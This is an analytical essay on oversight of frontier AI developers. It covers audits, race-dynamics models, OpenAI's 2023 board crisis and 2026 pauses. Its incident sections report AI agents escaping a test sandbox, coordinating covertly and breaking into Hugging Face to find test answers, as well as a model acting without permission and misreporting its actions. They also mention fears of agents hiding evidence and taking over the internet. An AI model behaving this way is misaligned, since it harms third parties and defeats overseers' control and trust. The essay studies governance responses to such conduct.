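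Trump's task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, has the broader job of reporting on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due 120 days after its creation on 4 October, at about the beginning of February 2027. According to Baker Botts, it is also considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. The companies' first deadlines will have passed by about the time it reports, so it could compare what they promised with what they did.

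### Objections to required audits

Critics worry that a developer could write a vague safety plan, follow it exactly and pass every required audit while its models remained dangerous. Any law that mainly enforces a company's own promises carries this risk. The reply is that auditors should also test whether the promises are good enough and whether staff keep them in practice, as the auditors in the imagined cyberattack case did. To do this, auditors need a right of access, which the June draft in Congress would have granted and the White House Accord leaves to negotiation.

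An audit also needs agreed criteria. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposed federal framework on similar grounds. It argues that the obligations in the proposal have to be met in sequence, because duties such as third-party audits depend on prerequisites that the proposal does not state. This is a good argument for setting standards before audits begin, but a weaker one for waiting until the standards are perfect, since early audits can show which ones are missing.

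The shortage of people who understand both audit and AI is a more immediate problem, and audit firms must compete for them with developers that can pay far more. But not very many are needed. If five developers each had to audit five controls for each of four severe risks every year, there would be 100 audits a year. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 80 to 100 working days per audit, so these would take 8,000 to 10,000 days, or the full-time work of about 36 to 45 people. Training a few dozen specialists by 2028 seems feasible, particularly if the law makes audit firms confident that they will have customers. The external auditors that the accord's signatories agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 will probably have to learn on the job.

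Some also fear that rules will quickly become outdated. A test that worked for one model may miss the dangerous abilities of the next, and legislators cannot rewrite a statute every few months. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one test method in law. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

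This solves part of the problem, but competition could make verifiers more lenient, because a developer would have reason to choose the one least likely to delay a release. A regulator might discover that leniency only after an accident. Assigning verifiers to developers, or making developers change them every few years, would weaken the incentive to be lenient. Legislators could also focus on requirements that stay useful as models change. A law that gives the head of internal audit access to the board would still make sense after several generations of models, while a list of approved tests might be outdated within a year.

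Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out, according to Baker Botts. A yearly audit costs a small laboratory a much larger share of its revenue than it costs Google. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the June draft addresses much of this objection by exempting start-ups. But it also exempts any small company that trains a dangerous model before earning much money, so a threshold based partly on a model's abilities would be safer.

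An outside requirement is also only as reliable as the government that enforces it. The Trump administration prefers what the president calls "self-policing", and an attorney general may have little time or money for a technical case. Having several enforcers helps because the European Commission or a state can act when the federal government does not. This is the strongest reason to be wary of a federal law that removes state powers, even if its written audit rules are better.

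## Does the aim of building AGI make a company want oversight or avoid it?

Governments would have less need to force checks on frontier developers if the developers wanted them. The developers' leaders have a selfish reason to want them. A factory owner can pollute a river and avoid the harm by living upstream, but the worst disasters that AI companies describe would also hit their own staff, directors and shareholders. On this reasoning, a company working toward AGI should be more eager than most to learn that a safeguard is broken.

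But leaders who fear a less careful rival may resist anything that causes delay. They may also trust their own motives too much and think their company needs an auditor less than any other.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, where s is the safety level of the winning team alone.

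A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and each wants only its own victory (e = 1). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4. The follower can then cut its own safety to 0.1, score 0.5 and win. It would have only a 10% chance of avoiding a disaster, but it prefers that to losing, which it values at 0. To keep the follower from overtaking it even with no precautions, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, and it then wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

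The leader can keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without the follower trying to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The follower values a rival's success at half of its own, so letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3, so it doesn't try. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

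If an auditor in this example holds only the leader to a safety level of 0.5, again with e = 1, the follower wins with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to just over 80%. If a law instead holds both teams to at least 0.5, the follower can score no more than 0.1. The leader can then raise its safety to just under 0.8 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to just over 20%. A leader who fears a disaster might therefore refuse a check on her company alone but support the same check for everyone. A leader who only wants to win might do the same, since the law also raises her chance of success from 30% to almost 80%.

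Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What teams know about capabilities | Each wants only its own victory (e = 1) | A rival's success is worth half as much (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 50% | 0% |
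| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Teams that know their capabilities are nearly level have almost no lead they can give up to work on safety. Publishing capability test results could therefore make a fierce race more dangerous. A confidential audit of a safeguard avoids this problem because it doesn't show rivals how close they are.

Armstrong and colleagues say the model could be refined by making information fuzzy, letting enmity differ between teams, or having the race unfold step by step. They also mention uncertainty about safety levels, which matters most for internal audit. Every team in the model knows its own safety level, but a real board may believe its company's level is 0.5 when engineers have loosened a filter and lowered it to 0.3. The model also treats each team as a single person, so it cannot represent directors who disagree with their chief executive.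 It ends with the first AI, whereas real developers release several AI models a year and can learn from accidents.

### Trust in oneself and in rivals

All the teams in that model face the same odds at the same safety level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds the belief that one's own company is safer than its rival. It calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". Let V be the value of AGI to the company that builds it, I the cost of building it, and D the damage from a disaster. The company thinks it has a probability π_self of keeping AGI safe and that its rival has a probability π_rival. The advantage of going first instead of second is then:

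π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

Suppose V is 100, I is 95 and D is 1,000. If the company thinks it and its rival each have a 90% chance of keeping AGI safe, going first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 95 = −5, so it would rather not race. The damage doesn't affect this choice because a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. If the company still gives itself a 90% chance but its rival only 80%, going first also avoids 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 of expected damage, so it is worth 95.

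The last term grows with D, so the more dangerous a company believes AGI to be, the more it will want to go first if it thinks it is safer than its rival. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at most one can be right about being safer. An outside auditor who examined both against the same criteria could show that their safeguards were equally good, which would remove the extra 100. A company's internal auditors could correct only its estimate of its own safety, but that would still help.

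Research on AI races between countries gives more reason for hope. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between racing and pausing without knowing whether the AI they want can be built, and finds that self-interest alone can favour a pause. Companies should find it easier than countries to hold back, because a government can bind them. But companies, like countries, need evidence that their rivals are keeping their word, and auditors can supply some of it.

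### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter offers another way out of the race. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

In the two-team example, a follower that kept this promise would let the leader take full precautions, so the promise would be very valuable if rivals believed it. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how likely it is to succeed. People caught in the Saviour's Trap would rarely consider a rival careful enough, and those who expected to win would never believe that a rival was close to building AGI first.

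OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on its Charter's promise to step aside, without withdrawing it. The principles it published in April do not mention stepping aside, and in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those principles. Euronews (2026) reported, based on the omission, that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". That goes a little too far, since the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

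The trigger may also be closer than it was in 2018. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. That differs slightly from the Charter's definition of AGI, but if OpenAI expects its own models to reach this point, a rival at a similar level could soon meet the two-year test.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

From 2019, OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft under a contract that would end Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through later agreements.

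| Period | Who decided whether OpenAI had built AGI | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, with a profit test of about $100 billion from 2023 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to verification by an independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
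| Since 27 April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing; revenue payments run through 2030 regardless |

TechRadar described the early clause as vague and said only OpenAI could invoke it. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring AGI, so it had a reason to exaggerate its progress, while Microsoft had a reason to deny it. The profit test made a premature declaration harder but had little to do with safety, because a model can be dangerous long before it could earn $100 billion.

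In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Both companies accepted an independent check because each stood to lose money if the other made the final decision. This fits the view that companies build the controls that people with money ask for. The published terms gave the panel a role only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and did not mention any power to delay a release.

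The same deal allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI, something it had previously been barred from doing, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. In the race model, a third serious competitor usually raises the chance of disaster. With e = 1 and everyone's capabilities known, the chance would rise from 67% to 75%.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. If he is right, OpenAI has lost a financial reason to declare AGI too early, which is good for honest reporting. But independent experts have also lost an occasion, under the contract, to test OpenAI's claims about AGI.

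### What leaders say about slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had become much better since the summer at building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

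He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He described today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thought an extra year or two of safety research would be well spent. This argument is reasonable, although someone could always claim that the next model would teach researchers even more. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds a paradox of this kind in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful.

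Embedded evaluators were the only measure Amodei committed Anthropic to adopting on its own. The limits on speed would need coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with governments such as China's. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his view that regulation works best because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had already said publicly in June that it would support a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. One would expect these positions from a leader in the two-team race, which benefits from a shared limit but loses by limiting only itself.

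For that reason, critics have trouble taking the proposal at face value. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to set. The American Conservative expects a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply with the rules. Both objections show that Anthropic would benefit, but the proposal could still reduce the risk. Other companies' reactions are a little more informative, since a speed limit could keep them behind Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, but endorsing an essay requires very little of them.

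The New Indian Express also doubts that anyone could enforce a speed limit. Arms treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Outsiders do face this difficulty, but an auditor inside the company could read the schedule of training runs and ask the engineers what each is for. A company that really wanted a shared speed limit would therefore have a strong reason to want auditors whom its rivals could trust.

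In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes how he hopes competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the race model, precautions would then make up for part of the slowdown they cause. If they made up for half, a leader ahead by 0.3 could adopt a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3 without falling behind, even with e = 1. Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, because it works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

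He still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he proposes laws that would limit speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus for investors that the company's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. But in September, Amodei had written that developers must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic wants a law against full self-improvement but will keep automating its research until there is one, which would again be how a company in a race behaves.

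Anthropic warns investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If that happened, oversight would suffer too, because even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic even plays down its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. It has reason to sound cautious to the public and competitive to investors, and neither document shows whether it will put caution or competitiveness first when it has to choose.

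Christiano has a similar fear but responded by joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, where he can help stop a release. He thinks AI could take over AI research within several months to several years. Six months after that, he writes, algorithms might have improved more than in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also worries that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to seek power and hide evidence of what they did. He puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year.

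Christiano joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce this risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He agrees with Amodei that an acceptable level of risk requires national and international coordination. But he lists "slowing development as necessary" among the steps a developer can take alone, whereas Anthropic makes slowing down depend on others. His statement shows that someone who takes the danger very seriously can want strong oversight at the frontier. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI wants such oversight, because OpenAI needed another separate director for its Foundation by October anyway.

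### How to tell the two directions apart

Public warnings are poor evidence that a company's leaders want oversight, because leaders who want to win the race could issue the same ones. Refusing to slow down unilaterally doesn't prove bad faith either, since in the two-team example a check on only one team made a disaster more likely.

A company's attitude to internal audit is more revealing. An audit team costs little, doesn't need rivals' consent and gives them no information. It slows the company only if it finds a fault that the directors think is worth fixing. A company that fears a disaster and believes its safeguards work therefore has little reason to refuse an audit team, even in a close race. If it has no audit team, it may be worried about what auditors would find, or it may have grown quickly and neglected to set one up.

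Other observations would help too:

| Situation | A company that wants oversight | A company that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Its lead over rivals shrinks | Gives auditors the same access and time as before | Narrows their access or shortens the tests |
| Auditors find a serious fault just before a release | Repairs it first, even if a rival releases a model in the meantime | Releases the model and promises a repair later |
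| An outsider offers to compare its safeguards with a rival's | Agrees to common criteria and publishes the result | Claims to be safer but keeps the evidence private |
| It approaches a limit that it set for itself | Keeps the limit and lets someone independent judge | Changes the limit or stops mentioning it |

The first situation should arise often. Yeni Safak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held a market lead for long, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic fell behind in the third quarter of 2026 before recovering with a new model. In the race model, a leader's safety level rises and falls with its lead. If a company's auditors lose access whenever a rival catches up and regain it when the company pulls ahead, competition explains the company's behaviour better than its mission does. If their access stays the same through several such changes, the company probably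 wants the oversight.

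## Have boards and trusts used their power to stop a company?

A report about a broken safeguard helps only if the people who receive it are able and willing to stop the company. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. It is much less clear whether any board or trust had a part in those pauses.

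### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Four voted to dismiss Altman: the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair.

- **Friday 17 November.** The four directors told Altman of his dismissal in a video call. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes their public explanation that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did.
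- **Saturday 18 November.** OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the directors had acted because communication had broken down, and not because of wrongdoing or a safety problem. Investors pressed the board to take Altman back.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman returned to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group.
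- **Monday 20 November.** More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

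The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. TIME attributes his return to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees made their threat to leave believable, because they could go together without losing their jobs or their research. The board therefore risked losing nearly everyone who could carry out the mission it had dismissed Altman to protect.

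### What the directors knew

Much of the board's information came privately from Altman's colleagues. According to Fortune (2025), Murati and Sutskever were among several executives who had raised questions about him. In pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo with screenshots, most of which came from Murati. He sent it in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak.

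Some of the directors' doubts were about safety controls. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In one example from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

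OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. They also criticised the old board for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

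The crisis may still have had something to do with safety, although people often cite this review as evidence that it did not. If directors cannot trust what a chief executive tells them, they cannot trust what he says about safeguards. Toner's account and the lawyers' finding can both be true if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind but no longer believed they would hear about one.

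The 2026 trial of Musk's suit revealed more about Altman's outside interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. These holdings show that a board may need to check a chief executive's outside interests as well as his account of the company's models, though they don't prove that the directors were right to dismiss Altman in 2023.

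### What internal auditors could have given the board

Auditors routinely check claims like the one about GPT-4's features. They would have compared the list of features with the safety board's written approvals and told the directors that two approvals were missing, without a director having to think to ask. Auditors also check whether managers have declared their interests in suppliers and partners.

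An audit team could also have given Murati and Sutskever somewhere to take their complaints. The auditors would have looked for records that supported or contradicted the screenshots and asked Altman for his side. This would have supplied two of the things WilmerHale found missing, an inquiry and a chance to respond. Few heads of internal audit would want to investigate their own chief executive alone, so the board would probably have hired outside lawyers to finish the investigation, but it would have done so before dismissing Altman rather than afterwards.

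With a written finding, the directors could have taken a smaller step before dismissing Altman, such as requiring a signed approval for every release or having the auditors confirm what he told them. They could also have shown the finding to Microsoft and the staff, who received one vague sentence and had no way to judge whether the dismissal was justified.

But auditors could not have changed who held power. Employees would still have owned shares whose value depended on the company's success, and Microsoft could still have offered them jobs. Better evidence might have persuaded some employees to stay, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded most, since a well-documented case against Altman would have threatened the value of their shares as much as a vague one.

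The weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. Dario Amodei said Anthropic's checks and balances made such a crisis much harder. When TIME published its article in 2024, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected only one of five directors, so Israel's answer was easy to defend. The trust can now elect a majority, and that majority could dismiss Amodei. If Israel's answer were still true, the trust would be a weak check on the chief executive, because it could never bring about his sudden dismissal.

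### Who knew about OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the incident, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems.

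OpenAI's people had seen signs of this behaviour weeks earlier. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted security staff, who traced the activity to a hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
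| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that someone had taken control of a shared system | They took the system offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to connect their agents with the break-in | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

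About eight weeks after the first observation, OpenAI therefore concluded that its agents had attacked another company. It told the public within a day, but did not publish an account of the May and June warnings until 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June decision to let the test continue.

OpenAI has admitted the failure. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should" have, and blamed weaknesses in how staff had escalated early warnings. IANS Research mentioned the response failure in the headline of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

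The weakness was in reporting more than in detection. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been valuable, but people inside the company already had weeks of warning. One team knew about the message board in May, and security responders found it again in June. The leaders of the July response did not know about it, so they repaired the damaged system and let the tests restart. OpenAI did not explain in its report why this information never reached them.

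Internal auditors might well have missed the agents' methods, which surprised specialists, but they could have found the reporting problem without understanding those methods. They could have picked a few earlier alerts and asked who received each one, who decided whether to stop the test, and whether that person had the authority to decide. If nobody could answer, the auditors would have had a finding for the board before July.

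The outside investigation did not fill this gap either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the meetings, messages and decisions of May and June, from which outsiders would have learned more about the company's controls. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that independent researchers later found further incidents, which they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

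The public record does not show when the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee first heard about the agents. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July announcement that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their impact, so the committee was involved within about a day of the discovery. Nothing OpenAI published then or in August indicates that anyone had told the committee about the May and June warnings. If the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board, the committee very probably didn't either.

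OpenAI also had trouble confirming that it had switched the models off. According to the technical report, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the affected family of models had been shut down. On 29 July, the company found another version still in use and shut it down. A director who asked on 24 July whether the dangerous models were off could have been wrongly told, in good faith, that they were.

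### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and September. The last column lists the person or group that OpenAI or the press publicly linked to each decision.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Publicly connected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The hacking test | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Security responders |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model involved | The same | "OpenAI" |
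| 7 August | Internal work on a coming model, Astra, that did not meet new security rules | Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities | "We", under the Preparedness Framework |
| Announced 18 August | Training by trial and reward for models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Both of the above | "We" |
| By 25 September | Training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got around internet limits on 20 September | "OpenAI" |
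| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It failed internal safety standards | The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain |

The committee does not appear in the last column. OpenAI did not mention it in its three main announcements on Astra and the training pause: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). All three attribute decisions to "we". Because the company's own decisions rest with the chief executive, management probably ordered the pauses. The committee could have asked for them privately, but no public evidence establishes that it did.

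A written rule may have mattered more than any individual's decision when OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company did so "as required by" its framework. Fortune (2026) described the training pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at that level of danger. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) linked the slowdown to a model's escape. OpenAI's own post gives both reasons, and they probably reinforced each other.

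The pause held up a significant amount of work on GPT-6 Astra for more than two weeks, and OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after it first restricted work on the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly available model. By the time of the release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough. That may have been correct, but OpenAI made the judgment itself while wanting to release the model, and it did not say whether the committee had agreed.

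Toner called the August pause a positive sign, and argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. The same article listed several recent departures of senior people responsible for safety and ethics, and a pause depends on such people to judge when it should end.

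After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told staff to pause any activity that triggered an alert of the most severe class unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. An early test of the new rules came on 20 September, when the monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. The training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was in the most severe class, staff were about two hours late, though that is still much better than a delay of weeks.

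### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of the company giving up a finished product for safety. The model sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Part of the problem came from the model giving up less often on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the danger of unauthorised actions.

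Accounts differ on how final the decision was. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, but Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays. The decision was also a smaller setback for OpenAI than it might seem. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had added two other models to its range the week before and promised more soon.

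Jain's public role suggests that a manager in charge of safety could stop a release, or at least persuade someone who could. This reflects well on OpenAI's management, but it is little evidence of how the board would act. The directors would need to use their own power only if management wanted to release a model that the directors thought unsafe, and no public case of that kind has arisen since the committee gained its present powers.

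Toner, interviewed in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), called the delay a good decision. She added that the real question for every developer is whether the public can trust it when a competitor is "breathing down their neck". OpenAI shelved the model during intense public scrutiny, one day before its annual developer conference. It is not yet known whether it would do the same under less scrutiny.

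### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic had a similar problem at about the same time. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

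Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government agency that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 19, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These counts do not show which company's models are more dangerous, because the agency may have tested them for different lengths of time or on different tasks.

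Like OpenAI, Anthropic has stopped some work. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. There is no public evidence that its board or its trust ordered this, or that the trustees knew about the break-ins before they were announced in July. The trust's right to advance notice of major corporate actions does not cover failed tests, so the trustees would depend on management to tell them.

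Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system. It attributed this to a mistake by an independent company that was testing the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). In such a case, the tester has to notice the problem and tell the developer, and someone at the developer has to tell its leaders. An internal audit that covered only Meta's own staff would miss any failure by the tester to report.

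Google does not appear in either account of the summer's incidents. Its models may have behaved better, or its tests may have been better isolated. Google may also have missed an incident, or noticed one and not disclosed it. Google DeepMind's framework does not specify who can block a deployment, so even if the company published an incident, outsiders might not learn who had made the deployment decision.

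### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Before any of these incidents, Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and replaced much of the old policy with published safety plans and regular risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

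The reasoning is similar to that of the leader in the two-team race, where stopping alone may only let a less careful rival win. A team with a long lead risks little by stopping, so a promise that depends on having such a lead is more credible than one the company would probably break under pressure. Outsiders could also learn more about the dangers from the risk reports than from a simple promise.

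Transformer, a publication on AI policy, published a critical assessment titled *The end of voluntary pauses*. The strongest objection concerns who decides whether a lead is significant. No developer has held a lead for long, so Anthropic could argue at almost any time that its lead was too short. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue development in a close race, when the old pledge was most valuable because every other incentive favored speed.

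OpenAI's experience six months later partly supports the critics. Its framework still contained a commitment to pause, the company invoked it for Astra, and development slowed. A written promise can evidently matter even in a close race. But Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge, still paused some of its training that same summer.

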